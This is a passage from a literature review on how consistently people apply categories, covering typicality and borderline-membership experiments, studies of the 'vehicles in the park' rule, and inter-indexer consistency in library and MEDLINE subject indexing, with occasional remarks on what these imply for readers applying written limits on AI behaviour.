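Rosch and Mervis then gave each item a family resemblance score. An attribute shared by 12 of the 20 vehicles would add 12 points to each of those vehicles' scores. The scores closely matched other students' ratings of typicality, or how good an example of the category each item was, with rank correlations between 0.84 and 0.94. The five most typical vehicles had 36 attributes in common, while the five least typical had two. For fruit the figures were 16 and zero. Rosch and Mervis think people feel sure that a category has a common core, even when they can't name it, because the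 examples they think of are the best ones, which do have a lot in common.

The test was difficult for the classical view to pass. Students had a minute and a half to list whatever features came to mind, so they may have left out a defining one. The items also included a telephone as furniture and a foot as a weapon. Many people would not count these as members of those categories, so a definition doesn't have to cover them.

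Typicality is also different from membership. A typical grandmother has white hair and bakes cookies, but any woman whose child has a child is a grandmother, whatever her hair color. *A Re-examination of Graded Membership in Animal and Artifact Categories* objects that earlier studies confused the two, so their evidence for degrees of membership might only be evidence for degrees of typicality. Researchers have to ask yes-or-no questions about membership to find out whether membership itself is unclear.

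### Asking the same people twice

In *Natural categories*, McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978) asked 30 Princeton undergraduates to judge 540 item-category pairs, such as "apple" and "fruit". The students judged all the pairs again about four weeks later. Another 24 students rated how typical each item was on a ten-point scale.

The students agreed with each other, and with their own earlier answers, about highly typical items and about items that had nothing to do with the category. They disagreed about items in between, such as bookends as furniture. Verheyen, Hampton and Storms (2010), in *A probabilistic threshold model*, give the 1978 results for three possible vehicles:

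| Item | Typicality as a vehicle | First and second answers |
|---|---|---|
| Car | High | Everyone said yes, and nobody changed |
| Parachute | 4.38 out of 10 | 52% yes and 48% no, and 30% of students changed |
| Apartment | Low | Everyone said no, and nobody changed |

Over the whole list, students gave the same answer 88% of the time, but that average includes many easy items.

The changed answers matter because differences in values, dialect or training can't explain them. The same student gave both answers, and few students will have learned much about parachutes in four weeks. Carelessness is also unlikely to explain them, since nobody made a mistake on the car or the apartment.

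The parachute figures also show roughly how much disagreement comes from each source. Two students picked at random would give different answers about 50% of the time (2 × 0.52 × 0.48), while one student asked twice gave different answers 30% of the time. These figures would be the same if all the students had been equally undecided, so the 20-point gap reflects lasting differences between students, some of whom leaned toward yes and others toward no. If everyone had the same leanings, two students would still disagree about 30% of the time. A few students may have remembered their first answers, which would make the true instability higher. A written ruling that parachutes are not vehicles could remove both kinds of disagreement, but only for parachutes.

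### Why one person's answer changes

In *The construction of categorization judgments*, Koriat and Sorka (2015) propose that people have no stored answer to most questions about whether something belongs to a category, and work one out each time from whatever comes to mind. Someone deciding whether an olive is a fruit might compare it with an apple, then with a prune, and then recall that nobody puts olives in a fruit salad. When Koriat and Sorka asked nine people to list considerations for and against calling an egg an animal, some wrote that eggs contain DNA or come from chickens. Others wrote that eggs can't breathe, or that Jewish dietary law treats them as neither meat nor milk.

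In their model, a person recalls up to seven such clues, stops early if three in a row favor the same answer, and goes with the majority. If 70% of the clues about olives favor "fruit" and a person considers seven of them, that person will call olives a fruit 87% of the time. Asked twice, the person will give different answers 22% of the time, even without learning anything in between.

Koriat and Sorka tested the model on 33 students, who judged 100 pairs seven times over two sessions a week apart. The researchers had picked many of the pairs because people were likely to disagree about them. In the first round, an average of 79% of students gave the majority answer, and they were unanimous on only 15 pairs. In later rounds, students repeated their first answer 89% of the time. As the model predicts, students were less confident when they gave the less common answer. On pairs that divided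 the group, the majority rated their confidence at 85 out of 100 on average, and the minority at 75.

Low confidence therefore helps somewhat to identify borderline cases. But a person who is 75% confident may not think a case is worth flagging, so an instruction to flag doubtful cases would probably leave many borderline ones unflagged.

The model assumes that everyone draws on largely the same pool of clues, so it predicts that people will disagree with each other about as often as with themselves. But the students who judged the parachute disagreed with each other more often than with themselves. Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023) offer a reason in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*. From people's ratings of how similar things are and what features they have, they estimated that even common nouns have at least ten to thirty measurably different meanings in the population. People also tended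 to assume, wrongly, that others shared their meaning, so two readers who hold different versions of a category may each see nothing to discuss.

### The threshold curve

In prototype theory, an alternative to the classical view, people compare an item with a mental summary of the category's usual features. If the item is similar enough to pass some threshold, they count it as a member. Since the threshold varies between people and from day to day, the share of people who count an item as a member should rise along an S-shaped curve as items become more typical, much as it does in the earlier example of tall men.

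In *Similarity-based categorization and fuzziness of natural categories*, Hampton (1998) checked this with 482 of the pairs from the 1978 study. Typicality ratings from one group of students predicted 86% of the variance in how often the other group said yes. Hampton's equation for the curve is *z* = −2.91 + 0.57*t*, where *t* is the typicality rating, corrected for differences between the lists. The normal distribution converts *z* into a percentage. The last column below is calculated from the second, assuming that two people answer independently.

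| Corrected typicality | Predicted share saying yes | Chance that two people disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4% | 7% |
| 4 | 26% | 39% |
| 5 | 48% | 50% |
| 6 | 69% | 42% |
| 8 | 95% | 9% |

The correction differs between categories, so a raw rating such as the parachute's 4.38 doesn't translate directly into a row of the table.

On 324 of the 482 pairs, between 5% and 95% of answers were yes. Researchers put doubtful items on these lists because they wanted to study them, so the result doesn't show that two thirds of ordinary cases are borderline.

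Verheyen and colleagues used the threshold idea to build a model that distinguishes strict readers from unpredictable ones, and applied it to answers from 250 students at the University of Leuven. The chance that a reader says yes is 1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*β* − *θ*))), where *β* is the item's similarity to the category, *θ* is the reader's threshold, and *α* sets how steeply the chance rises with similarity. Suppose *α* is 1 and an item is one unit above a lenient reader's threshold and one unit below a strict reader's. The lenient reader says yes 73% of the time and the strict one 27%, so they disagree 61% of the time. If the strict reader adopts the lenient reader's threshold, they still disagree 39% of the time. In this example, training readers to be equally strict would reduce disagreement, but most of it would remain.

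### Where typicality predicts badly

Hampton found 36 pairs that were well off the curve. Fewer people counted whales, porpoises and seals as fish than the typicality ratings predicted, and more people counted tomatoes and olives as fruit. Appearance seems to have influenced these typicality ratings, while some knowledge of biology influenced the membership judgments. People rated fever as fairly typical of diseases and orange juice as fairly typical of fruit, but rejected them as members more often than predicted, probably because fever is a symptom and orange juice is a product of fruit. Unfamiliar items such as the lamprey got low typicality ratings even from people who might accept that a lamprey is a fish. Ratings from another 20 students supported these explanations.

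People also rejected refrigerators, stoves and sewing machines as furniture more often than expected. Hampton suggests that they preferred to call these items appliances, although the typicality raters had less reason to think of that alternative. If so, adding a category to a list can change how readers apply the neighboring categories, even if the wording of those categories stays the same.

Some psychologists doubt that similarity explains membership at all. Lance Rips asked people about objects such as a disc midway in size between the largest quarter and the smallest pizza they could imagine. Across a set of such objects, people placed the object in the category whose size can vary, like pizzas, in 63% of answers, but judged it more similar to the category whose size is fixed, like quarters, in 69%. Rips concluded that people classify by what they know about how a category works. Hampton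 replied that an object may need to be more similar to coins to count as a coin than to pizzas to count as a pizza, and that a later study found the effect only when people thought aloud.

A better written definition should change people's answers if they classify by rules, but it should have less effect if they classify by resemblance. Klein describes an experiment in which Allen and Brooks (1991) taught people an explicit rule and had them study examples. Allen and Brooks then showed them new items that closely resembled an old example but differed in the one property that mattered under the rule. People often put these items in the wrong category. Worked examples in a specification could mislead readers in the same way when a new case resembles one of them but differs in a decisive detail.

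### Giving people a purpose

People may disagree about whether a television is furniture because they haven't been told the purpose of the question. Someone planning the look of a living room might call it furniture, while someone counting electrical outlets might not. Some psychologists have argued that much apparent vagueness arises because people have different contexts in mind.

Hampton, Dubois and Yeh (2006), in *Effects of Classification Context on Categorization in Natural Categories*, tested how context affects category judgments, using eight categories of 24 items each. Three groups of 20 students at the University of Chicago judged, yes or no, whether each item belonged to its category, then did so again three to four weeks later. One group was given no context. A second was given practical purposes, such as sorting a department store's stock list so that staff could find things.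 The third was given technical purposes, such as advising a government agency on which crops a regulation for vegetables should cover.

| Purpose given | Answers in the minority | Same answer on retest |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.6% | 90% |
| Practical | 17.1% | 91% |
| Technical | 18.0% | 89% |

None of these differences was statistically reliable, although the experiment had a better than 97% chance of detecting a five-point difference in either measure. For moderately typical items, up to about 35% of answers disagreed with the majority and about 18% changed on retest, whatever the purpose.

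The department store scenario was a partial exception. When students classified tools for the store's stock list, minority answers fell from 24% to 17%, and students repeated their own answers slightly more often. They seem to have pictured the store's departments and copied them. Most people already know roughly where a store keeps its tools, so this scenario gave students a shared set of classifications as well as a purpose.

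To check whether students had ignored the stories, Hampton and colleagues asked 40 more to explain each one aloud and spend a minute describing how they would decide. Minority answers stayed at 17% for the practical purposes but rose to 21% for the technical ones. The recordings showed that students understood the stories. Some looked for defining features but didn't apply them systematically, and many said they would go by gut feeling. Hampton and colleagues suggest that the extra disagreement may have come from students inventing different rules. People who try to follow a regulation that gives no definition may also have to invent their own.

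In a third experiment, another 40 students could choose a degree of membership instead of a plain yes or no. Even for items in the middle of the typicality scale, they chose a degree only 25% to 30% of the time. Many people evidently see a definite answer in cases where the group disagrees.

These results leave open whether other purposes would help, because Hampton and colleagues deliberately avoided purposes that favored particular items. They expected that if a foundation for public fitness had to decide what counts as a sport, people would be more likely to include disco dancing and exclude chess. The purpose "regulate vegetables fairly" doesn't help people decide whether a mushroom counts as a vegetable. A statement of purpose in a policy is therefore more likely to produce agreement if it bears on the doubtful cases.

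Agreement also varied with the kind of category. In the first experiment, an average of 10% of answers about fish differed from the majority answer, compared with 22% for sports and 24% for sciences. Limits on AI behavior concern activities, so the figures for sports and sciences may be the better guide to how much people would disagree about such limits, though two categories are a small sample.

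All of these percentages come from students who judged everyday nouns without training, definitions or anything at stake. A trained reader with a written definition might do much better on the same items. But the students never had to interpret a long message or guess its author's intentions, and nobody was trying to get a forbidden item past them. The experiments are good evidence that familiar words have unstable boundaries, but they don't show how often professional readers would disagree.

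### Testing the rule against vehicles

Experiments on Hart's park example come closer to real limits because participants judge whether someone has broken a rule. *An experimental guide to vehicles in the park* (Struchiner, Hannikainen and Almeida, 2020) compared the influence of a rule's wording with that of its purpose, the point on which Hart and Fuller had disagreed. It found that wording had the stronger influence overall. People followed the text more closely, and gave less weight to moral purpose, in conditions that encouraged analysis than in conditions that encouraged a spontaneous response.

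The balance also varied from person to person. One reader might therefore admit Fuller's memorial truck while another excludes it, even if both agree that it is a vehicle. As in the dispute over Elmer Palmer's inheritance, a more careful definition wouldn't make them agree. The contrast with Hampton's students suggests that the effect of careful thought depends on whether people share a text. Careful thought drew people toward the text when they had one, but it made Hampton's students, who had only a category name and a technical purpose, disagree more.

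In *Comparative judgement for experimental philosophy*, researchers studied the rule against vehicles in the park by showing people two candidates at a time, rather than asking whether each one is a vehicle. One group chose the better example of a vehicle, and another chose the worse violation of the rule. Combining many of these choices gives each candidate a score. People often find it easier to compare two things than to judge one alone, but the scores don't show where the rule stops applying.

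Rosch and Mervis's list ranks 20 vehicles from most to least typical, with the bicycle seventh, the airplane eighth, the wheelchair twelfth and skates eighteenth. Two park keepers could agree on this order while one banned only the first four items and the other banned everything down to skates. No cutoff in this order could ban skates but allow wheelchairs, though a park might well want to do that.

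### Choosing a name instead of applying one

People discussing categories often cite a much lower figure for agreement, from *The Vocabulary Problem in Human-System Communication* (1987). Furnas and colleagues studied the words people spontaneously choose for things, because computer users at the time had to guess the right word for a command or a file. In each of the five subject areas, two people chose the same word with a probability below 0.20.

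In that experiment, Furnas's participants had a thing and needed a name for it, whereas a safety reader has a name and must decide whether it covers a thing. People who almost never choose the same name for a thing can still agree perfectly on whether a given name fits it. Suppose a thing has five equally good names and each person picks one at random. Two people will pick the same name only 20% of the time, but both would say yes to all five if asked whether each name fitted. This may be roughly what happened with Iivonen's indexers, who chose "strikes", "industrial action" and "labour disputes" for the same book.

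We can therefore infer little from the figure of 0.20 about how consistently people would apply "harassment" to a message. It is more relevant to a policy author who expects different people to invent the same category names, or to a reader who must search a long list for the best term. Library indexers also search a long list, but their vocabulary is approved in advance, so they don't have to guess which synonym a colleague would use.

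## How far professional indexers agree

When two trained indexers describe the same document with terms from the same approved list, they often share fewer than half of the terms they use between them. Soler Monreal and Gil-Leiva report that studies since the 1960s, most of them using Hooper's measure, found roughly 10% to 60% consistency. They conclude that inconsistency is inherent in indexing. The untrained students who judged parachutes and bookends were more consistent, but they only had to answer yes or no to each pair.

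### Watched tests and accidental duplicates

Some researchers test agreement by giving several indexers the same documents. The indexers know that someone will compare their work, so they may take more care than usual. These tests also tend to be small. F. W. Lancaster's 1968 test used three indexers and 16 articles, and Soler Monreal and Gil-Leiva struggled to find more than nine professionals for theirs.

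Other researchers look for documents that two people have indexed in their ordinary work. Sometimes a database indexes the same article twice by mistake. Sievert and Andrews compared 71 such duplicates from *Information Science Abstracts* in 1991, and Leininger compared 60 from PsycINFO, a psychology database, in 2000. In other cases, two institutions catalogue the same item independently. Chen compared the records for 3,307 books in two large Chinese catalogues.

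Documents indexed twice by accident are the best evidence of how far indexers themselves agree, because the indexers were not being observed and normally worked under the same rules. Records from two institutions can differ even if every indexer follows instructions perfectly, because the institutions may have different rules.

Mork and colleagues collected the results of several medical studies, including Lancaster's. Lawrence Leonard tested indexers on 100 articles in 1975 and then reviewed two decades of similar work in *Inter-indexer consistency studies, 1954-1975* (1977). In *Indexing consistency in MEDLINE* (1983), Funk and Reid found the largest set of accidental duplicates, 760 articles that the National Library of Medicine had indexed twice.

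*A Study of Indexing Consistency Between Library of Congress and British Library* (Tonta, 1991) compared the subject headings that the two libraries had given to 82 books on library science. *Indexing Consistency* (Reich and Biever, 1991) compared the terms that two agricultural databases had assigned to the same 236 journal articles. Both databases took their terms from the same list of 48,000. For *Inter‐indexer consistency in graphic materials indexing at the National Library of Wales*, Vaughan Hughes and Rafferty (2011) had different indexers at that library describe the same pictures.

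| Study | What it compared | Documents | Hooper's measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lancaster, 1968 | Indexers in a test | 16 medical articles | 46.1% |
| Leonard, 1975 | Indexers in a test | 100 medical articles | 48.2% |
| Funk and Reid, 1983 | Accidental duplicates in one database | 760 medical articles | 55.4% |
| Tonta, 1991 | Two national libraries | 82 books | 16% for exact matches, 36% for partial matches |
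| Reich and Biever, 1991 | Two agricultural databases | 185 articles on agronomy | About 14% |
| Reich and Biever, 1991 | Two agricultural databases | 51 articles on animal nutrition | About 29% |
| Vaughan Hughes and Rafferty, 2011 | Indexers at one library | Pictures | 10.8% to 48.0% |

Reich and Biever reported positive agreement of 24% and 45%, which the table converts to Hooper's measure.

Knowing that their work would be compared doesn't seem to have made indexers much more consistent. The MEDLINE indexers, who didn't know, agreed more often than those in Lancaster's and Leonard's tests, but this is weak evidence because the articles and decades were different. Scores differed more between indexers from separate institutions (14% to 36%) and medical indexers at one institution who used a single vocabulary and set of rules (46% to 55%).

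The pictures are an exception, since all the indexers worked at the same library. The indexers assigned an average of 3.8 terms to each picture. Two people who each assign that many would share fewer than one term at the bottom of the range and about two and a half at the top. Vaughan Hughes and Rafferty describe their study as small, and found it made little difference whether the picture was a photograph.

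Measured agreement also depends heavily on what counts as a match. Tonta's figure more than doubles when partial matches count. Library of Congress headings often have several parts, and McCarthy's *The Reliability Factor in Subject Access* describes how these varied for directories of graduate programs. Many had headings like "Sociology—Study and Teaching (Higher)—United States", but for others the cataloguer had left out "(Higher)" or the country, or had added "Directories". An exact-match rule would treat these headings as completely different. Iivonen (1990), in *Interindexer consistency and the indexing environment*, compared indexers from different organizations by their terms, their concepts and the aspects of the document they had covered. Agreement was low on all three, but the level differed clearly from one to another.

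### The articles that MEDLINE indexed twice

Funk and Reid's 760 articles came from 42 journal issues, or about 18 per issue, which suggests that the library had accidentally processed whole issues twice. If so, nobody had selected the articles for being easy or difficult. The study's other strength is that it reported different kinds of terms separately. The last column below shows how many terms two indexers would share if each assigned ten of that kind.

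| Kind of term | Example | Hooper's measure | Shared out of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine tags | "Male" | 74.7% | 8.6 |
| Places | "Paris" | 56.6% | 7.2 |
| Main subject headings | "Lung" | 48.2% | 6.5 |
| All of these together | | 55.4% | 7.1 |

The routine tags cover things like species, sex and age group. They are compulsory, so indexers have little need to judge what is important enough to tag. Even so, about a quarter of the different tags came from only one of the two indexers. Few medical articles leave doubt about what "male" means, so most of these differences were probably oversights.

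Indexers agreed on places only about eight percentage points more often than on main subject headings, such as those for diseases or treatments, even though the meaning of a place name is seldom in doubt. If doubts about meaning caused most of the disagreement, the gap should be much larger. This suggests that much of the disagreement about subject headings would remain even if everyone understood each heading in the same way. The comparison is imperfect, because one indexer may choose "France" where another chooses "Paris", and because subject headings have more near-synonyms than places do.

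Comparisons between studies also depend on which terms are counted. Lancaster and Leonard included the routine tags, so the figure to compare with theirs is 55.4%, not 48.2%. Marcetich and Schuyler left the tags out of a 1981 study of 50 articles and got only 39%.

Funk and Reid also found that indexers agreed more about an article's central topics than about its peripheral ones. For example, two indexers working on an article about aspirin after heart attacks will probably both record the drug and the disease. They are less likely to agree on whether two paragraphs about stomach bleeding should get their own heading.

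Agreement fell again when indexers added qualifiers to their headings, as in "Lung/abnormalities", because both people then had to choose the same heading and the same qualifier. If they agreed on the heading 65% of the time, and on the qualifier in 80% of those cases, they would agree on the combination only 52% of the time. Indexers agreed more about qualifiers when Funk and Reid ignored which heading each was attached to, so some pairs had noticed the same aspect of an article but recorded it under different headings. A policy that asks readers to name both a category and a subcategory is likely to have a similar problem.

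### Why indexers choose different terms

Part of the disagreement arises because indexers assign different numbers of terms. If one indexer assigns twelve terms to an article and another assigns six, Hooper's measure can't exceed 50%, even if all six appear among the twelve. Indexers for Reich and Biever's two databases assigned similar numbers of terms on average, 8.8 and 9.8 for the agronomy articles, but they rarely assigned the same number to any one article.

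Longer lists also cover more of an article's minor topics. The databases shared almost the same number of terms per article in both fields, an average of 2.2 for agronomy and 2.6 for animal nutrition. Positive agreement was still nearly twice as high for animal nutrition, because its lists had about six terms instead of nine. Reich and Biever concluded that the chance of a match falls as indexers use more terms. Vaughan Hughes and Rafferty found the opposite tendency, but their indexers used fewer than five terms per picture on average, so an extra term may still have described something obvious.

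Indexers also differ about which aspects of a document are worth recording. The National Library of Medicine's rule about "significant" discussion is vague in the same way as the word "child". Two indexers can agree on what stomach bleeding is but disagree about whether two paragraphs on it count as a significant discussion. This borderline case comes from the instruction on when to use headings, not from the heading itself.

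House policies also lead indexers to choose different terms. The US National Agricultural Library, which produced one of Reich and Biever's databases, told its indexers to use a crop's scientific name before harvest and its common name afterwards, which contradicted the instructions in the shared list of terms. The other database's indexers chose terms mainly to suit its printed indexes. Reich and Biever point out that searchers often can't see such policies, so they can't predict which term an indexer used.

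A large vocabulary also has several names for much the same thing. One database used "planting date" where the other used "sowing date", and "crop density" where the other used "plant density". For plants in cold weather, indexers could choose among "cold stress", "cold injury", "cold resistance", "winter hardiness" and "winter survival". The databases also differed in level of detail, as when one assigned "rumen gases" to an article for which the other listed three gases separately. Reich and Biever thought consistency became harder to achieve as a vocabulary became more specific. They recommended grouping near-equivalent names in the vocabulary and allowing only one of them as a term.

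Only some of the remaining disagreement concerns what a term covers. McCarthy, a reference librarian, argued in 1986 that library users could rely on headings for people, places, chemical compounds and historical periods, but not for topics that are harder to define. Five directories of online databases in McCarthy's library had eight different headings among them, none of them shared by all five. McCarthy also cites an earlier study by John Christ of 109 catalogue entries on six social science subjects, such as "role" and "culture". Cataloguers had given them 188 headings, of which 121 were different. The books weren't identical, so some of the variety was justified. But the contrast between definite and indefinite subjects resembles the one in Hampton's experiment, where students disagreed about sports and sciences more than twice as often as about fish.

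*Goals and strategies for the indexing of publication types and study designs* (Smalheiser, Menke and colleagues, 2026) uses Gertrude Stein's *The Autobiography of Alice B. Toklas* to illustrate doubt about what a term covers. The book has the form of an autobiography, but by the usual definition it is a biography, because Stein wrote it about someone else. Smalheiser and colleagues think an indexer who classifies works by their form should call it an autobiography. The choice matters less in the National Library of Medicine's vocabulary, which treats autobiographies as a kind of biography, so a search for biographies will find the book either way.

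A made-up example shows how these causes can combine. Suppose two indexers describe an article about how wheat survives the winter. One assigns ten terms and the other eight, and five are the same. They have used 13 different terms between them, so Hooper's measure is 38%. The eight terms that don't match might be these:

| Terms that only one indexer chose | Number of terms | Cause |
|---|---|---|
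| "Planting date" and "sowing date" | 2 | Two names for one idea |
| Wheat's scientific and common names | 2 | Different house policies |
| Three minor topics | 3 | Different ideas of what is worth recording |
| "Cold injury" | 1 | Doubt about whether slight frost damage counts |

If the indexers had one name for each idea, one policy on crops and a rule that excluded minor topics, they would share seven terms out of eight, or 88%. Doubt about the meaning of a term would cause all the remaining disagreement. The proportions in this example are invented. Reich and Biever identified most of these causes in real records but didn't count how many mismatches each one produced, and they thought differences in the choice of concepts were especially hard to analyze.

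Another way to separate the causes is to have the same person do the work twice. In *A study of indexer consistency*, Hurwitz (1969) had indexers describe book chapters again four to six months after first indexing them. For comparison, indexers also described chapters that a colleague with a similar background and experience had already indexed. House policy and training can't explain many of the differences between one person's two attempts, as with the students who changed their minds about parachutes.

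### Judging terms one at a time

Indexers sometimes leave out a term that fits, so agreement should be higher when a second professional decides whether to accept each assigned term.

Pouliquen, Steinberger and Ignat, in *Automatic Annotation of Multilingual Text Collections with a Conceptual Thesaurus*, tested how far professional indexers agree when using EUROVOC, a vocabulary of about 6,000 terms that the European Parliament and other institutions use for their documents. The terms are mostly abstract, such as "protection of minorities", and scope notes define them. Two professional indexers reviewed terms for 162 English texts and 98 Spanish ones. Some terms came from earlier human indexers and others from a computer program, and the reviewers didn't know which were which.

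The English reviewer accepted 78% of the terms that human indexers had assigned, and the Spanish reviewer accepted 87%. These figures include a few terms that the reviewers thought slightly too broad or too narrow. The reviewers also accepted many terms that the indexers had probably left out. Indexers had assigned an average of 5.65 terms to each text in the English collection, but the English reviewer found about eight suitable terms per text. The Spanish reviewer found between eleven and twelve. Pouliquen and colleagues attribute part of the difference between the reviewers to how generous each one was.

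This task is closer to a safety reader's than ordinary indexing is, because someone else has already proposed the category. But the percentages aren't equivalent to Hooper's measure, because they count only the terms on the first indexer's list. The reviewers may also have been reluctant to overrule a plausible choice. Even under these conditions, which favor agreement, they rejected between 13% and 22% of the first indexer's terms. Some of those rejections will have been about importance, because EUROVOC indexers are supposed to list only the few most relevant topics.

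*Consistency in Knowledge Organization* (Hjørland, 2006) describes a study by Svenonius and McGarry of Library of Congress headings for 100 books. They hypothesized that there is a clear right and wrong heading at least 80% of the time, and concluded that cataloguers can assign headings objectively. Hjørland doubts the assumption, common in this research, that every document has one best set of terms. In Hjørland's view, an indexer chooses what is important based on the index's purpose, so two different lists may both be good.

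### Consistency and quality

Many librarians hoped to judge the quality of their indexing by its consistency. In *Is interindexer consistency a hobgoblin?*, Cooper (1969) set out two hypotheses about how consistency and quality might be connected, and refuted both with a counterexample. Cooper concluded that measuring consistency would give little information about quality until someone worked out equations relating consistency to successful searches.

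Indexers can be consistent and wrong. Hjørland gives the example of indexers who have learned to rely too heavily on titles. Wilson (2025), in *Sometimes the apple does fall far from the tree*, mentions a *Nature Cancer* editorial titled "Tackling Metastasis", which a program indexed under "Football" and "Athletic Performance" and under nothing related to cancer. Two copies of that program would agree perfectly. Two careful human readers might choose different headings for the spread of cancer and score lower on consistency, but a searcher would have a much better chance of finding the editorial.

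Inconsistent indexing still causes problems. Reich and Biever found that a searcher who wants everything on plants and cold has to enter all the related terms at once, which returns more irrelevant articles. Disagreement also guarantees some error when a question has a right answer. If two readers give opposite answers to 20% of yes-or-no questions, one of them must be wrong each time, so their average error rate is at least 10%. It could be much higher, because both may be wrong on questions where they agree.

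Zunde and Dexter (1969), in *Indexing consistency and quality*, proposed a measure that gives indexers more credit for agreeing on important terms than on minor ones. Two people who both record an article's main subject but differ over its side topics would score higher than two who do the reverse. Funk and Reid's indexers agreed most about central topics, so they would probably score higher on this kind of measure than on Hooper's.

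Database producers had been measuring consistency instead of quality, because measuring quality directly is slow and expensive. In 1981 Rolling, after whom library researchers named their version of positive agreement, examined when this was justified. Funk and Reid used their own consistency figures only as a measure of reliability. They thought nobody could measure indexing quality directly, because there is no single correct way to index an article.

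Consistent readings of a limit on behavior have some value even when they are wrong, because people who have to obey the rule can plan around a reader who always makes the same mistake. But high agreement among safety readers would not show that they were enforcing the rule its author intended. Cooper's objection is especially relevant when the readers are copies of one AI model, since they may share every misunderstanding.

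### Whether the headings were correct

Several researchers have recently checked whether articles in MEDLINE fit the headings attached to them. These checks examine one heading at a time, so they don't depend on how many terms an indexer usually assigns. But many of the articles had no human indexer. People did nearly all of the indexing until 2011, when the library began trying automatic indexing on a few journals. In April 2022 it moved all journals to a program, MTIA, and in 2024 it replaced that with a machine-learning model, MTIX. Human indexers now review only some of the results.

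The clearest figures for human indexers concern randomized controlled trials, in which researchers assign patients to treatments by chance. The category is important to doctors, and random assignment is a fairly definite feature. Smalheiser and colleagues estimate that human indexers missed about 3% of articles reporting such trials and mislabeled about 5%. Professionals can therefore apply some category names very accurately to large numbers of documents.

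Other headings have been applied much less accurately. The library introduced "Overdiagnosis" in 2021 and defined it as a correct diagnosis that doesn't help the patient, such as finding a tumor that would never have caused harm. Gram, Kramer and colleagues (2025) examined all 227 articles that had received the heading by September 2024 in *Trends in use of the new MeSH term "overdiagnosis"*. They judged that 61 of the articles (26.8%) were not about overdiagnosis in the library's sense. Instead, 37 were about misdiagnosis, 13 about false positives and 10 about overtreatment, and one was unrelated. The sample includes both human and automatic indexing, and Gram and colleagues didn't report separate error rates for the two.

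Most of the mistakes involved related ideas that the definition excludes, and many doctors also use "overdiagnosis" loosely. Gram and colleagues also checked a random sample of 109 articles that contained the word but lacked the heading, and only 54 used the word in the library's sense. The sample was a tenth of all such articles, so roughly 540 articles about overdiagnosis lacked the heading, compared with 166 that had it. Some of the 540 may have discussed the subject too briefly to qualify for the heading.

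Gram and colleagues needed to agree with each other before they could check anyone else's work, so they revised their coding rules over four rounds. Two people then independently coded 30% of the articles and disagreed on only 5 of 235 codes. Some of those codes covered easier questions, such as an article's area of medicine, so the result doesn't show how often two specialists would disagree about overdiagnosis itself. But the low disagreement makes it less likely that a quarter of the articles were borderline cases.

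Smalheiser and colleagues found an even higher error rate for "Adaptive Clinical Trial", the heading for trials whose design can change as results come in. By their count, 46.7% of the articles with this heading did not use such a design. Many of these articles reported on one part of a larger adaptive trial. The library seems to have classified them by the larger trial, while Smalheiser and colleagues think an article should have the heading only if its own design is adaptive. Much of the apparent error may therefore come from the lack of a rule for such articles, and one sentence in the instructions could supply it.

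Some definitions don't give indexers enough guidance. Case reports usually describe one patient or a few, while case series usually analyze larger groups, but the library's definition of "Case Reports" doesn't distinguish between them. Indexers have applied the heading to many articles that their authors call case series. Indexers also use "Cross-Sectional Studies" both for research with that design and for reviews that discuss such research. They sometimes accept an author's description of a study without checking it, and authors in different fields use the same words differently.

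Smalheiser and colleagues argue that many of these categories should have a score between 0 and 1 instead of a plain yes or no. Each article would get a score for each type of study, estimating the probability that a human indexer would apply the label. Of 100 articles with a score of 0.5, indexers should label about 50. The score resembles the threshold curves that psychologists fitted to judgments about fruit and furniture. Users could choose their own cutoff, so someone reviewing all the trials of a drug might set it at 0.01 to avoid missing any. Indexers would still disagree about the articles in the middle, because the score doesn't make those articles any clearer.

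In *Algorithmic indexing in MEDLINE frequently overlooks important concepts*, Amar-Zifkin, Ekmekjian and colleagues (2025) assessed 711 records that the program MTIA had indexed in early 2023 without human review. Two librarians listed each article's main concepts from its title and abstract before looking at the program's headings. They judged the indexing inadequate in 47% of the records. In 43% of all records, the program had missed an important concept, and in about 10% it had used a heading that was too general.

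A human reader would hardly make some of the program's other mistakes. It gave an article on chronic urticaria, a skin condition, the heading "Copper", probably because the authors abbreviated the condition to "CU". It gave an article about cauliflower-shaped warts the heading for cabbages and their relatives. Wilson studied this kind of mistake in 1,705 records that programs had indexed under "Malus", the scientific name for apple trees. The heading was wrong in 135 of them (7.9%). In 80 of those, the authors used the word in a figure of speech, such as "bad apples", and in 50 it was part of a name or technical term, such as Apple, Inc.

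These errors happened because the programs matched words without accounting for their meaning in context, not because "copper" or "apple" has an unclear boundary. A better program can avoid them. MTIX had indexed 82 of the records in Wilson's sample, all correctly, although that is a small number and apples are an easy category to define.

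## What raises agreement among indexers: vocabulary, definitions and training

Reich and Biever wanted vocabularies to allow only one name for each idea. Slamecka and Jacoby had already tested vocabulary aids of this kind on chemical patents in 1963. Patents were hard to index consistently. In an earlier test by the same researchers, three experienced indexers shared an average of only 16.3% of their terms, and three beginners shared 12.6%. These figures come from a survey of indexing research by the US standards agency now called NIST.

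### Aids that prescribe and aids that suggest

Slamecka and Jacoby compared three indexing aids. Two were prescriptive, meaning that indexers had to follow them. An authority list, which gives the approved form of each term, is a prescriptive aid. Prescriptive aids raised consistency from 8 or 9% to 33%. The third aid was suggestive, meaning that it showed related terms that indexers could use or ignore. NIST reports that suggestive aids were detrimental because they "enlarge the indexer's semantic freedom of term choice".

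Slamecka explained the difference in an article that the National Bureau of Standards' *Evaluation of Information Systems* (1967) summarizes. A prescriptive aid replaces synonyms with a single term and sets a limit on how specific a term may be. A suggestive aid only draws the indexer's attention to other possibilities. Suppose two indexers describe a patent for a zinc paint that stops steel from rusting:

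| Aid | First indexer | Second indexer | Hooper's measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Rust prevention, paint, zinc | Corrosion control, coatings, steel | 0% |
| Prescriptive list | Corrosion control, coatings, zinc | Corrosion control, coatings, steel | 50% |
| The same list with related terms | The same three, plus galvanizing and pigments | The same three, plus oxidation and surface treatment | 25% |

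The prescriptive list makes the indexers agree when they had the same idea but used different names for it. It doesn't help them decide whether to record the zinc or the steel. The related terms are all reasonable, but each adds a decision that the indexers make separately.

A suggested term raises agreement only if both indexers are likely to accept it. If each indexer independently accepts a fraction *p* of the suggested terms, they will agree on those terms at a rate of about *p* / (2 − *p*) by Hooper's measure. When each accepts half, the rate is 33%, which would lower the average of a pair who otherwise agree 50% of the time. Each would have to accept more than two thirds of the suggestions to raise that pair's agreement.

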